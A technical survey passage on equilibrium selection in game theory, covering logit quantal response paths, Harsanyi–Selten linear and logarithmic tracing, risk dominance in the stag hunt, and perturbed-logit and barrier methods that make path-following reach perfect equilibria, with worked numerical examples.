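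### Why the branch can end at an imperfect equilibrium

In the running example, player 1 chooses B with probability 1/(1 + exp(λ)), which is also player 2's advantage from L over R. The logit formula multiplies the advantage by λ, so player 2 chooses L with probability

1/(1 + exp(−λ/(1 + exp(λ)))).

| λ | Probability of B | λ times the advantage of L | Probability of L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 |
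| 1 | 0.269 | 0.269 | 0.567 |
| 1.28 | 0.218 | 0.278 | 0.569 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 0.238 | 0.559 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.033 | 0.508 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 0.00045 | 0.5001 |

Player 2 becomes more sensitive to payoffs as λ grows, but the payoff difference between L and R shrinks much faster than λ rises. The probability of L therefore peaks near 0.569 and then falls back to one half. The path ends at T with an even mixture of L and R, which is not perfect because L weakly dominates R. Checking regret would not reveal this problem, because at λ = 10 neither player could gain more than 0.00005 by switching.

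A larger gain from L only delays the result. If player 2 gained 100 instead of 1 from L after B, the probability of L would be 0.966 at λ = 5 but only 0.511 at λ = 10. Someone who stopped at λ = 5 would wrongly conclude that the path selects L.

More generally, suppose two strategies tie in the limit but one is better by Δ along the path. The ratio of their probabilities is exp(λΔ), so the weaker one becomes rare relative to the better one only if λΔ grows without bound. But perfect equilibrium requires a weaker strategy to become rare however small its disadvantage. Hou and colleagues likewise note that the limits of standard logit equilibria need not be perfect. In their own method, the trembles shrink slowly enough to break such ties in favour of the better strategy.

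The three-player minority game contains ties of both kinds. Each player picks one of two options and gets 1 if no one else picks it, and 0 otherwise. If player 1 picks the first option and player 2 the second, player 3 gets 0 either way, so any mixture by player 3 gives a Nash equilibrium. *Congestion, equilibrium and learning* (2007) shows that, of the equilibria in which player 3 mixes, only the one with an even mixture is a limit of logit equilibria. Players 1 and 2 each lose a fixed amount by switching, so their mistakes vanish exponentially and do not break player 3's tie. Yet all these equilibria are perfect, because player 3 stays indifferent if the other two err equally often. So logit limits can exclude perfect equilibria as well as include imperfect ones.

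Suppose that players 1 and 2 both pick the first option and player 3 picks the second. Players 1 and 2 get 0 and would still get 0 by switching, but each gains from staying if the other leaves by mistake. If each leaves with probability a, the advantage of staying is almost exactly a, and a ≈ 1/(1 + exp(λa)). As λ grows, a falls slowly, to about 0.034 at λ = 100, because a player loses less by leaving when the other leaves less often. The product λa still keeps growing, so the probability of staying tends to 1 and the pure equilibrium is a limit of logit equilibria, as *Congestion, equilibrium and learning* also shows.

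Strict equilibria and totally mixed equilibria are always perfect, so the failure can occur only when there is a tie that involves an unused or dominated strategy. In almost every normal-form game, all Nash equilibria are proper, so the problem does not arise. But game trees often produce exact ties, and people most want a refinement for games with this structure.

### A model of play and a method of computation

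To describe human play, researchers use the model with a finite λ estimated from data. In the two-by-two game at the start of the first section, player 1 gets 2 at (Up, Left) and chooses Up half the time in the only Nash equilibrium. That probability depends only on player 2's payoffs, so raising player 1's payoff of 2 would not change it. In the logit equilibrium, player 1 chooses Up with probability 0.590 at λ = 1 and 0.562 at λ = 5, so the model predicts that a player's own payoffs do matter, a difference that experiments can test.

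Goeree and colleagues also point to the centipede game, in which two players alternately choose whether to take the larger share of a growing sum or pass. In every Nash equilibrium the first player takes immediately, but fewer than 10% do so in laboratory experiments. Because such data are noisy, a theory that explains them needs to give every outcome a positive probability and make errors less likely the more they reduce a player's payoff.

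Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, prove that the general model can reproduce any distribution of behaviour in any normal-form game if the payoff errors can be chosen freely, so no data could contradict it. Goeree and colleagues reply that this freedom comes from letting the errors differ across strategies or depend on one another. With independent and identically distributed errors, a player with two choices must choose the better one at least half the time, and data can contradict that. This answers the criticism for the logit model, which has only λ to adjust, but it makes the model's predictions depend on an assumption about errors, which nobody observes directly.

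For computation, the intermediate values of λ need not describe how real players behave. The method relies on the branch existing, its limits being Nash equilibria and regret falling as τ falls. The model can fit laboratory data well at λ = 1 even if the endpoint is an imperfect equilibrium, so a good fit there is not evidence that the endpoint is sensible.

Yi's results show how far the two uses can diverge. In the games he studies, each player chooses an effort level, and their payoff depends on that effort and on an order statistic of everyone's efforts, such as the minimum or the median. Any common effort level is an equilibrium, and higher ones give everyone a higher payoff. Yi proves that with a continuous range of efforts and a quadratic penalty for missing the order statistic, logit equilibria converge to the most efficient equilibrium as the noise vanishes. But in experiments with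 the median version, groups of nine settled on whatever median they had started with, which was usually inefficient.

Path following can also be used for estimation. Bland and Turocy trace the branch and look for the point that makes the observed choices most likely. They compare this with a shortcut that computes each strategy's payoff from the observed frequencies and then fits logit replies to those fixed payoffs. The shortcut avoids solving for an equilibrium, but it turns the game into separate decision problems, and its results can be misleading when the equilibrium involves randomisation.

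### The branch as a homotopy

Turocy (2005), in *A dynamic homotopy interpretation of the logistic quantal response equilibrium correspondence*, treats λ as the parameter of a homotopy and follows the branch numerically to compute a Nash equilibrium. The software package Gambit uses his method. Between turning points, differentiating the logit formula shows how each probability moves:

d ln xᵢ(a)/dλ = [uᵢ(a) − ūᵢ] + λ[u′ᵢ(a) − ū′ᵢ].

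Here uᵢ(a) is the expected payoff of strategy a, and u′ᵢ(a) is its rate of change as the other players' strategies move along the branch. The bars denote averages over player i's strategies, weighted by their current probabilities.

The first bracket on its own is the replicator equation from evolutionary biology, in which a strategy's share grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the average. With a single decision maker, payoffs do not depend on anyone else's choices, so the second bracket is zero and the branch is a replicator path with λ as time. In a game, the second bracket adds the effect of the other players' adjustments. In the running example, the first bracket pushes player 2 towards L as long as player 1 sometimes chooses B. The second pushes player 2 towards R because B is becoming rarer. The two effects balance at λ ≈ 1.28, where the probability of L peaks.

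Turocy likens the path to the tracing procedure of John Harsanyi and Selten, in which players start with a common prior belief about what everyone will do. In the procedure's linear form, each player maximises t times the payoff against the prior plus 1 − t times the payoff against the others' current strategies, as t falls from 1 to 0. Both methods start from a problem in which no player needs to predict how the others will respond, and gradually make the players' choices consistent with one another. Turocy also proves that, under a monotonicity condition, the principal branch in two-by-two games leads to the risk-dominant equilibrium, which is safer when players are unsure of each other.

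In the tracing procedure, players reply exactly to a belief that is partly wrong until the end, whereas in a logit equilibrium their beliefs are correct at every λ but their replies are noisy. This changes the result in the running example. With a uniform prior, the tracing procedure gives player 2 an advantage of t/2 from choosing L, because player 1 always chooses T and only the prior puts any weight on B. The advantage shrinks with t, but player 2 replies exactly and so chooses L for every t > 0, and the path ends at the perfect equilibrium (T, L). On the logit branch, player 2 also has a reward for mixing, whose weight 1/λ falls much more slowly than the advantage of L.

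## Choosing the starting point and the equilibrium it selects

In a game with several equilibria, the equilibrium a path reaches depends largely on where the path starts. The logit branch always starts at uniform play, while the tracing procedure starts at a belief that the analyst supplies. Harsanyi and Selten meant the procedure to model how rational players could settle on one equilibrium.

### Tracing from a common prior

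Harsanyi proposed the procedure in 1975. Any two players hold the same prior belief about a third, because both derive it from the payoffs in the same way. With p for this common prior, player i maximises

t·uᵢ(xᵢ, p₋ᵢ) + (1 − t)·uᵢ(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ).

as t falls from 1 to 0. At t = 1 each player simply chooses a best reply to the prior, and these replies usually contradict it. With three or more players, the weights apply to whole profiles: with probability t all the opponents follow the prior, and otherwise they all follow their current strategies. A player's belief along the way therefore treats the opponents' choices as correlated, although the opponents randomise independently.

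The stag hunt is a standard example of a game with two plausible equilibria. Two hunters each choose between a stag, which they can only catch together, and a hare, which either can catch alone.

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Hare | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

The game has two strict equilibria, one where both players hunt stag and one where both hunt hare. In a third equilibrium, each hunts stag with probability 3/4. If the prior puts 0.8 on stag, stag earns 3.2 and hare earns 3, so both players start with stag. Stag then earns 4 − 0.8t, which rises as t falls, so the path ends with both hunting stag. If the prior puts 0.7 on stag, stag earns only 2.8, so both players start with hare. Stag then earns 2.8t, which falls with t, so the path ends with both hunting hare. Once t drops to 5/6, both hunting stag is also an equilibrium of the altered game, but no curve connects it to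 the start.

Neither of these paths moves. Herings and Peeters (2001), in *A differentiable homotopy to compute Nash equilibria of n-person games*, work through a game of Harsanyi and Selten's in which the path does. The players receive (2, 1) if both take their first choice, (1, 4) if both take their second, and nothing otherwise. The prior puts probability 1/2 on player 1's first choice and 2/3 on player 2's. Player 1 expects 4/3 from the first choice and 1/3 from the second, while player 2 expects 1/2 and 2, so player 1 starts with the first choice and player 2 with the second. At t = 1/2, both of player 1's choices earn 2/3, and player 1 moves all the way from the first to the second while t stays at 1/2. Player 2 keeps the second choice throughout, so the path ends at the equilibrium with payoffs (1, 4). A separate curve, which exists only for t ≤ 2/5, joins the other two equilibria.

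*Computation of the Nash Equilibrium Selected by the Tracing Procedure* (Herings and van den Elzen, 1998) distinguishes the existence of a path from its uniqueness. At least one path always leads from a best reply against the prior to a Nash equilibrium. Harsanyi showed that, for any given prior, almost every game has only one such path. The stag hunt with a prior of exactly 3/4 is an exception. Stag and hare both earn 3 against that prior, so every profile is an equilibrium at t = 1. All three equilibria of the original game are also equilibria for every smaller t, so a path leads from t = 1 to each of them.

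### The logarithmic version

Harsanyi's logarithmic tracing procedure removes such ambiguities by adding a logarithmic barrier to each player's payoff. In one form, the barrier is tη Σ ln xᵢ(a), where η is a small positive constant. Each player's payoff is then strictly concave in their own probabilities. At t = 1 the payoff doesn't depend on the other players' strategies, so there is exactly one starting point, close to a best reply against the prior. The procedure follows the path to t = 0 and then takes the limit of the endpoints as η goes to zero.

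The logarithm also helps with convergence. Its derivative is 1/xᵢ(a), so multiplying each first-order condition by xᵢ(a) gives polynomial equations. A bounded curve defined by polynomials can't oscillate forever like sin(1/t), so it converges to one point. Herings and Peeters report that Stephen Schanuel, Leo Simon and William Zame used algebraic geometry to prove that the logarithmic procedure reaches exactly one Nash equilibrium in every game. Harsanyi states that whenever the linear procedure gives a unique answer, the logarithmic one gives the same answer.

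In the stag hunt with a prior of 3/4, let q be the probability of stag. The condition for a symmetric equilibrium is

(1 − t)(4q − 3) + tη(1/q − 1/(1 − q)) = 0.

At t = 1 the solution is q = 1/2. For smaller t the first term is negative at q = 1/2, so q drops below 1/2 and continues to 0, whatever the value of η. The barrier draws the players towards uniform play, against which hare is the better choice, so the path leads to the equilibrium in which both play hare.

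### A smooth form of the linear path

The linear path has a kink wherever a player starts or stops using a choice. Between kinks it satisfies a smooth system of equations, but the system is different for each set of choices in use. If player i has mᵢ choices, the number of possible sets is the product of 2^mᵢ − 1 over all players, or almost 16 million for four players with six choices each.

Herings and Peeters replace all these systems with one. In a best reply, a choice can have a positive probability or earn less than the best available payoff, but not both. A single number α for each choice can therefore record both quantities:

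probability = max{0, α}², shortfall = max{0, −α}².

The equations require that each choice's payoff plus its shortfall equal the player's best payoff, and that the probabilities add up to one. When a choice comes into use, its α passes through zero. Both squares have zero slope there, so the kink disappears and the equations are continuously differentiable throughout. For almost all games and priors, the solutions form finitely many smooth arcs and loops, and only one arc starts at t = 1. General-purpose path-following software can trace that arc. In two-player games, the pivoting algorithm of Antoon van den Elzen and Dolf Talman computes the same path exactly.

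Herings and Peeters also tested how much the prior affects which equilibrium is reached. They drew five random games of each size and traced each game from five random priors. With two players, they found at most two different equilibria per game on average. With four players and six choices each, the average was 4.8, so nearly every prior led to a different equilibrium. Games of that size have about 2,000 equilibria on average.

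### Risk dominance and the logit path

Harsanyi and Selten used tracing to define risk dominance, a criterion for choosing between two equilibria. Suppose two players can coordinate on A or B. Player 1 would lose *a* by deviating alone from (A, A) and *b* by deviating alone from (B, B), and player 2's corresponding losses are *c* and *d*. Player 1 prefers A if player 2 chooses it with probability above *b*/(*a* + *b*). If each player's belief about the probability that the other chooses A is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, player 1 chooses A with probability *a*/(*a* + *b*) and player 2 does so with probability *c*/(*c* + *d*). Harsanyi and Selten take these two probabilities as the prior.

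Player 1's best reply to this prior is A if c/(c + d) > b/(a + b), which simplifies to ac > bd. Player 2's condition reduces to the same inequality. Both players therefore start at the equilibrium with the larger product of losses, and tracing keeps them there. In the stag hunt, a player who deviates alone loses 1 if both were hunting stag and 3 if both were hunting hare. The products are 1 and 9, so hunting hare is risk-dominant, although hunting stag gives both players higher payoffs.

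The logit path also leads to hare. Against uniform play, stag earns 2 and hare earns 3. The equilibrium probability of stag satisfies

p = 1/(1 + exp(−λ(4p − 3))),

and along the principal branch it falls from 0.5 at λ = 0 to about 0.28 at λ = 0.5 and 0.06 at λ = 1.

Turocy's theorem, that the same happens in every two-by-two game that meets his monotonicity condition, holds for symmetric coordination games such as the stag hunt, but Zhang showed that it is too broad. Zhang and Hofbauer (2016) prove in *Quantal response methods for equilibrium selection in 2×2 coordination games* that it can fail when the two players' payoffs differ. The theorem also holds for asymmetric games in which both players prefer the same choice against uniform play. If that choice is A, neither player's probability of A can fall below one half, because each strictly prefers A as long as the other chooses it at least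 half the time.

A counterexample therefore needs players who prefer different actions against uniform play. Let the payoffs be (10, 1) if both choose A, (4, 4) if both choose B, and zero otherwise. The products of losses are 10 and 16, so (B, B) is risk-dominant. Against uniform play, player 1 prefers A, by 5 to 2, and player 2 prefers B, by 2 to 0.5. Player 1 has more at stake, so player 1's choices become precise sooner as λ grows. At λ ≈ 0.46, the only logit equilibrium has player 1 choosing A with probability 0.8, which makes player 2 indifferent. As λ grows further, both probabilities of A rise to 1, and the path ends at (A, A). Linear tracing from a uniform prior ends at (B, B) instead, because as t falls, player 1 switches to B at t = 4/7, before player 2 would switch to A at t = 2/5.

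The same game illustrates an objection that Herings and Peeters raise in their survey, that the logit selection depends on the numbers used to represent preferences. Halving all of player 1's payoffs changes neither player 1's preferences nor the best replies, so the linear tracing path is the same. (B, B) is also still risk-dominant, with products of 5 and 8. But at the same λ, player 1 now responds half as sharply. At λ ≈ 0.61, the only logit equilibrium has player 1 choosing A with probability 1/2 and player 2 choosing A with probability 2/7. From there the path leads to (B, B).

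The form of regularisation also affects which equilibrium the path reaches. Zhang and Hofbauer find that when a logarithmic barrier replaces entropy and miscoordination pays zero, the path leads to the equilibrium with the larger sum of square roots of payoffs. In the game above, √10 + √1 ≈ 4.16 exceeds √4 + √4 = 4, so the barrier path also ends at (A, A). If player 1's payoff of 10 were 8.95, the logit path would still end at (A, A), but the barrier path would end at (B, B).

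In many games these details do not affect which equilibrium is selected. *Quantal Response Equilibrium with Symmetry* (Friedman and Mauersberger, 2022) considers every smooth noisy response that is shared by both players, depends only on payoff differences and ignores the labels of choices. It gives conditions on the payoffs under which all such responses connect uniform play to the same Nash equilibrium, so the logit branch must reach that equilibrium.

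### Duplicated and dominated choices

Uniform play depends on how someone has listed the choices. Suppose each hunter can hunt stag in k identical ways, say with differently coloured hats, and let q be the total probability of stag. The logit condition becomes

q/(1 − q) = k·exp(λ(4q − 3)).

| Copies of stag | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | Path leads to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.003 | hare |
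| 2 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.005 | hare |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.95 | stag |

With four copies of stag, uniform play puts 0.8 on stag, which then earns 3.2, more than hare. The selection switches from hare to stag, although the hunters face the same decision as before. Having k copies of stag works like a bonus of τ ln k for hunting it. The bonus vanishes as τ goes to zero, but by then the path is already heading towards one equilibrium. With three copies, the path starts at the mixed equilibrium and stays there until another curve crosses it at λ = 4/3.

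A tracing prior that is uniform over the listed choices has the same defect. Specifying the total probability of hunting stag in the prior avoids this, because it doesn't matter how that probability is divided among the copies.

Dominated choices can have an even larger effect. Zhang proves that in a two-player symmetric game, adding one suitable strictly dominated choice can make the path end at any chosen strict symmetric equilibrium. In his example, the row player's payoffs are at first

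| | First | Second |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 2 |
| Second | 1 | 4 |

and the logit path ends with both players using the first choice. Zhang then adds a third:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Second | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Third | 0 | 2 | 6 |

The third choice always earns less than the second, so no rational player would use it. But uniform play gives it probability 1/3, and the second choice earns 7 against it. The path now ends with both players using the second choice.

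The simplest remedy is to merge identical choices and delete strictly dominated ones before starting. This fails for near-copies, which differ slightly in some payoff and shift the start almost as much as exact copies do. Zhang cites a result by Christian Hilbe that every differentiable quantal response function is sensitive to duplication, so a better formula for noisy choice would not help either. Such a function depends only on expected payoffs, so it can't distinguish duplicates from different choices with equal payoffs.

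One can supply the missing information by giving each choice a reference weight w(a), with the weights summing to one, and replacing the entropy with −Σ x(a) ln(x(a)/w(a)). The best reply is then proportional to w(a)exp(λu(a)). If the four copies of stag have weight 1/8 each and hare has weight 1/2, the path is the same as in the original stag hunt. But someone still has to decide which choices count as copies, and people may disagree about near-copies.

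Zhang does not regard the sensitivity as purely a defect, citing experiments by Russell Cooper and colleagues in which strictly dominated choices influenced which equilibrium people reached. Their results support the logit path as a description of behaviour, but a theory of rational play should select the same equilibrium whether or not the game includes options that no rational player would take.

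### Selection as a theory of rational play

Robert Aumann argued for selecting a single equilibrium in his foreword to Harsanyi and Selten's 1988 book, which Zhang quotes. A Nash strategy is optimal only if the other players follow the same equilibrium. If a theory selects several equilibria, the players don't know which one the others will follow, so the theory must select only one. Herings and Peeters apply this to computation. Any algorithm that converges for almost every game also selects an equilibrium, but the selection is arbitrary unless the method has a justification in game theory. They prefer tracing because it has such a justification. But with more than two players, the original linear procedure can end at an equilibrium that is not perfect, and a modified version is needed to ensure perfection.

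The weak point of the argument is the prior. Harsanyi wrote that the solution depends heavily on it. Liu (2011), in *Robust Equilibria under Linear Tracing Procedure*, shows that every Nash equilibrium is the result of tracing from some prior. An equilibrium can serve as its own prior, since players who expect it have no reason to depart from it at any t. Tracing therefore justifies an equilibrium only as far as one can justify the prior. Harsanyi and Selten had a rule for constructing priors, but they did not rely on tracing alone. Their 1988 theory gave precedence to an equilibrium with a higher payoff for every player, a priority that selects stag in the stag hunt. In 1995 Harsanyi abandoned that priority in favour of risk dominance, which selects hare.

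Reasonable criteria also conflict within a single game. Zhang gives a symmetric three-choice game with these payoffs to the row player:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Second | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| Third | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Each choice is the only best reply to itself, so all three give strict equilibria. The first is the best reply whenever the opponent uses it at least half the time, a condition commonly used to extend risk dominance to larger games. The third earns the most against uniform play, so linear tracing from a uniform prior stays at the third equilibrium. The logit path leads to the second. Assuming that the players are rational does not determine which of the three criteria they should share.

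Experiments have not settled the matter in favour of any of them. *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games*, Harsanyi and Selten's 1988 book, predicts that players will choose an equilibrium that is both risk-dominant and better for everyone. *Why Do Experimental Subjects Choose an Equilibrium* reports that only half of the subjects chose the corresponding strategy in a two-by-two game with such an equilibrium. Zhang notes that estimates of λ usually rise as subjects gain experience, which gives the logit path some support as a model of learning. But subjects who start from habits or conventions need not start near uniform play.

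The dependence on the prior is useful for computing equilibria. *Log Tracing*, a page in the sgamesolver documentation, recommends running the logarithmic procedure from many priors to find several equilibria and see how often each one appears. It warns that this will probably miss unstable equilibria, such as the mixed one in the stag hunt, which only exceptional priors reach. If there are records of how similar groups have played, the analyst can also base the prior on them and test it against new data. The equilibrium at the end of the path is then a prediction conditional on those records.

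## Making the path end at a perfect equilibrium

A path can end at an imperfect equilibrium if the regularisation, which rewards mixing, vanishes more slowly than the mistakes that should break a tie. Several methods prevent this by building deliberate mistakes into the game and making the regularisation vanish faster.

### How fast the regularisation must vanish

In the running example, player 2 is indifferent between L and R unless player 1 sometimes plays B. Suppose player 1 plays B by mistake with probability ε, whatever they intend. L then earns ε more than R, so with an entropy term of weight τ the odds of L over R are exp(ε/τ). The entropy term also adds roughly exp(−1/τ) to the probability of B, but this is negligible compared with ε in the cases below.

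Both alterations must vanish in the end, and the limit depends on how fast τ falls relative to ε:

| Entropy weight | Probability of L at ε = 0.01 | At ε = 0.0001 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ = √ε | 0.525 | 0.502 | 0.5 |
| τ = ε | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| τ = ε² | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1 |

Only the last row leads to the perfect equilibrium (T, L). When τ and ε shrink at the same rate, the limit depends on the payoff units. If player 2 gained 3 instead of 1 from L after B, the limit in the middle row would be 0.953.

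The weight τ = ε² is small enough here because a single mistake breaks the tie. With three players, breaking a tie may take two mistakes. Suppose player 3 gains from choosing L only if players 1 and 2 both err. The advantage of L is then ε², and with τ = ε² the probability of L again tends to 0.731. A weight of ε³ would work for that game, but with n players a tie may depend on n − 1 simultaneous mistakes. A method that works for every game therefore needs a weight that vanishes faster than any power of ε.

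One can also hold ε fixed, let τ go to zero, and then repeat with a smaller ε. Each run ends at an equilibrium of a perturbed game, so any limit of these equilibria as ε goes to zero is a perfect equilibrium. But this requires following a whole path for every value of ε, and if the game has several equilibria, successive runs can end near different ones. A single path along which ε and τ both shrink avoids both problems.

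### Barriers and quadratic terms

A logarithmic barrier might seem to need no separate mistakes, because it makes inferior choices much more likely than entropy does. Suppose both players in the running example have a barrier of weight τ and no other alteration. If x is the probability of B, player 1 maximises 1 − x + τ(ln x + ln(1 − x)), which requires

1/x − 1/(1 − x) = 1/τ.

For small τ, x is approximately τ. If q is the probability of L, player 2's condition is

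1/(1 − q) − 1/q = x/τ.

The right-hand side tends to 1, so in the limit q² + q = 1 and q = (√5 − 1)/2 ≈ 0.618. The barrier path ends closer to L than the logit path does, but still at an imperfect equilibrium. The barrier produces mistakes by player 1, but they shrink in proportion to the weight on player 2's own reward for mixing. The limit also depends on the relative weights of the two players' barriers. If player 1's barrier had ten times the weight of player 2's, the path would end with L at probability 0.910.

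A quadratic term, −(τ/2) Σ (x(a) − 1/2)² for a player with two choices, behaves differently again. Its slope stays finite as a probability approaches zero, so a choice can drop out completely. For all three terms, player 2's reply depends only on the advantage of L divided by the weight τ:

| Advantage of L divided by τ | Entropy | Logarithmic barrier | Quadratic term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.525 | 0.512 | 0.550 |
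| 1 | 0.731 | 0.618 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.910 | 1 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.990 | 1 |

With entropy or a barrier, the probability of L tends to 1 only if this ratio, r, grows without bound. When r is large, the probability of R is about exp(−r) with entropy and 1/r with a barrier. With the quadratic term, the probability of L reaches 1 at r = 1, but the path then has a kink where R drops out, and the profile is no longer totally mixed.

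### The perturbed logit model

*A Variant of the Logistic Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Cao, Chen and Dang, 2024) adds deliberate mistakes to the logit model and ties their size to the entropy weight. *Selecting Normal-Form Nash Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games* (Hou, 2026) builds on the same model.

The mistakes follow Selten's construction. One chooses a small total ε₀ and splits it among each player's pure strategies, giving strategy a of player i the positive share ηᵢ(a). If player i intends to play xᵢ, the strategy that the others face is

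πᵢ(a) = (1 − tε₀)xᵢ(a) + tηᵢ(a).

As t falls from 1 to 0, the total probability of a mistake falls from ε₀ to zero.

The entropy term has weight c(t) = exp(1 − 1/t), which is 1 at t = 1 and tends to 0 as t does. Player i maximises

(1 − c)uᵢ(xᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − c Σ xᵢ(a) ln(xᵢ(a)/wᵢ(a)),

where w is any totally mixed profile that the analyst picks as the starting point. Dividing by c leaves the best reply unchanged and turns this into a logit problem with λ = (1 − c)/c. The solution is

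xᵢ(a) = wᵢ(a) exp(λuᵢ(a, π₋ᵢ)) / Zᵢ,

where Zᵢ again makes the probabilities add up to one. At t = 1, λ is zero and every player uses w, so the start is unique. From there λ = exp(1/t − 1) − 1 rises to infinity. The ordinary logit path corresponds to ε₀ = 0 and a uniform w.

In the running example, let ε₀ = 0.1, split evenly so that each choice gets 0.05, and let w be uniform. Player 1 intends B with probability 1/(1 + exp(λ)) and also plays it by mistake with probability 0.05t.

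| t | λ | Total probability of B | λ times the advantage of L | Probability of L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 1.72 | 0.169 | 0.291 | 0.572 |
| 0.34 | 5.97 | 0.0195 | 0.116 | 0.529 |
| 0.2 | 53.6 | 0.0100 | 0.536 | 0.631 |
| 0.15 | 288 | 0.0075 | 2.16 | 0.897 |
| 0.1 | 8,102 | 0.0050 | 40.5 | 1.000 |

At first the probability of L rises to about 0.57 and falls back, as on the ordinary logit path. By t = 0.34 almost all of the remaining probability of L comes from the deliberate mistake, which shrinks only in proportion to t while λ grows exponentially in 1/t. The product of λ and the mistake probability therefore starts to grow, and most of the probability moves to L between t = 0.2 and t = 0.1, although the path up to t = 0.34 shows no sign of this.

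If c(t) were t, the product would tend to 0.05 and the path would end with L at 0.512. With the exponential weight, the size of the mistakes has little effect. Reducing ε₀ a hundredfold, to 0.001, only delays the change, so L reaches 0.88 at t = 0.085 instead of about t = 0.15.

The starting profile matters just as little in this game. If player 2 starts with probability 0.01 on L, that probability is 0.081 at t = 0.15 but again practically 1 at t = 0.1. An ordinary logit path with the same reference weights would end at the starting probability of 0.01.

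The same approach fixes the barrier path. Hou, Cao and Dang (2025), in *A Sequence-Form Characterization and Differentiable Path-Following Computation of Normal-Form Perfect Equilibria*, impose the mistakes as lower bounds and measure the barrier from those bounds, so its terms are ln(x(a) − tη(a)). They developed the method for game trees, but it also applies to a single choice. In the running example with lower bounds of 0.05t, a uniform start and total barrier weight c(t), the probability of L is 0.704 at t = 0.2, 0.839 at t = 0.15 and 0.983 at t = 0.1, where the bound on R allows at most 0.995. The barrier path moves towards L earlier than the entropy path but approaches it more slowly at the end, as the 1/r rule implies.

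### Why every limit is perfect

The running example is easy because L's advantage is exactly proportional to t. A general proof must also cover games in which players mix in equilibrium, where points on the path need not be ε-perfect. In the two-by-two game at the start of the first section, player 2 chooses Left with probability 1/3 in equilibrium. A logit reply makes Right twice as likely as Left only if Left earns τ ln 2 less than Right. Near the end of the path, Left is therefore strictly inferior but still has probability of about 1/3, whereas its probability in an ε-perfect profile would be at most ε.

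The proof instead involves finding an exact equilibrium of a perturbed game near each point of the path. Hou and colleagues give this argument for their barrier method, and Hou applies it to the entropy version. Let E be the set of pairs (x, t) in which x is an exact equilibrium of the game with mistakes of size t and no regularisation. At t = 0 there are no mistakes, so E includes (x, 0) for every Nash equilibrium x of the original game. With multipliers as extra variables, E is the solution set of a finite system of polynomial equations and inequalities.

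A point on the regularised path nearly solves this system, and its errors are at most proportional to c(t). The next step is to turn a small error in the equations into a small distance from E. Luo and Luo proved in 1994 that, for any polynomial system with a solution, the distance from a point in a bounded region to the solution set is at most

K · (error)^κ

for some positive constants K and κ. The path stays in a bounded region, so its distance from E is at most K·c(t)^κ, with a larger K to absorb the proportionality.

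The exponent κ depends on the game and can be small. For example, in the equation v⁵ = 0, an error of r in v⁵ means an error of r^(1/5) in v, so v can be 0.01 away from the solution even when the error in v⁵ is only 10⁻¹⁰. Since nobody knows κ in advance, the weight c(t) has to be small enough for every possible value of κ.

Let (x̃, t̃) be the point of E nearest to the path at t. Then t̃ differs from t by at most K·c(t)^κ. If this bound is smaller than t, then t̃ is positive, so x̃ is an equilibrium of a perturbed game, where mistakes have positive probability. As t goes to zero, so do t̃ and the distance between x̃ and the path. Every limit of the path is therefore a limit of equilibria of perturbed games, and so it is perfect.

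If t̃ could be zero, x̃ might be any Nash equilibrium. This happens in the running example when c(t) = t. Near the end of that path, player 2 chooses L with probability 0.512. The nearest member of E is the Nash equilibrium of the unperturbed game with the same mixture, and its distance from the path shrinks in proportion to t. The perturbed game's only equilibrium, in which player 2 intends L for certain, is almost 0.5 away.

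The exponential weight satisfies the condition for every κ. Writing s for 1/t gives

c(t)/tᵏ = e · sᵏ · exp(−s),

which tends to zero for every k because the exponential eventually outgrows any power. At t = 0.1, c is about 0.00012, compared with 0.001 for t³. At t = 0.02, it is about 5 × 10⁻²², compared with 10⁻¹⁷ for t¹⁰. Raising c to a small power κ gives exp(κ(1 − 1/t)), which also eventually falls below t. A weight of t³, by contrast, guarantees a perfect limit only if κ exceeds 1/3.

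For the same reason, the random shifts that make the path smooth are also multiplied by c(t), so they vanish faster than the mistakes. A shift that shrank only in proportion to t would eventually outweigh an advantage of order t² and could break a tie in favour of the wrong strategy.

### Which mistakes and which perfect equilibrium

When different patterns of mistakes support different perfect equilibria, the shares ηᵢ(a) help determine which equilibrium the path reaches. In the following game, player 1 always does best with T and has two possible mistakes:

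| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| T | 10, 0 | 10, 0 |
| M | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| B | 9, 0 | 9, 1 |

L is better for player 2 after M, and R is better after B. Neither dominates the other, so T together with any mixture of L and R is perfect. If M has a share of 0.06 and B has 0.02, L has an advantage of 0.04t and the path ends at L. If the two shares are exchanged, the path ends at R. If the shares are equal, the deliberate mistakes leave player 2 indifferent between L and R, and the path ends at the mixture in the starting profile w.

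Proper equilibrium excludes most of these outcomes. Player 1 loses ten units by playing M and only one by playing B, so B must be far more likely than M, and player 2 must choose R. Splitting the mistakes evenly ignores this difference. To reach a proper equilibrium, the method must make the probability of each mistake depend on the loss it causes, which changes along the path.

### Tracing with independent mistakes

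The tracing procedure already includes mistakes, because the players give some weight to a prior that may put probability on inferior choices. With two players and a totally mixed prior, the linear procedure is already a perturbed game. With more players, it can end at an imperfect equilibrium, and *A variant of Harsanyi's tracing procedures to select a perfect equilibrium* (Cao and Dang, 2022) addresses this case.

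The three-player example from the first section shows the problem. Player 1's choices T and B tie when neither opponent slips, T earns 1 more when exactly one slips, and B earns 1 more when both do. Suppose each opponent has a strictly dominant choice, but the prior gives each a 0.8 probability of slipping. Under the prior, both slip with probability 0.64 and exactly one with probability 0.32, so B earns 0.32 more than T in expectation.

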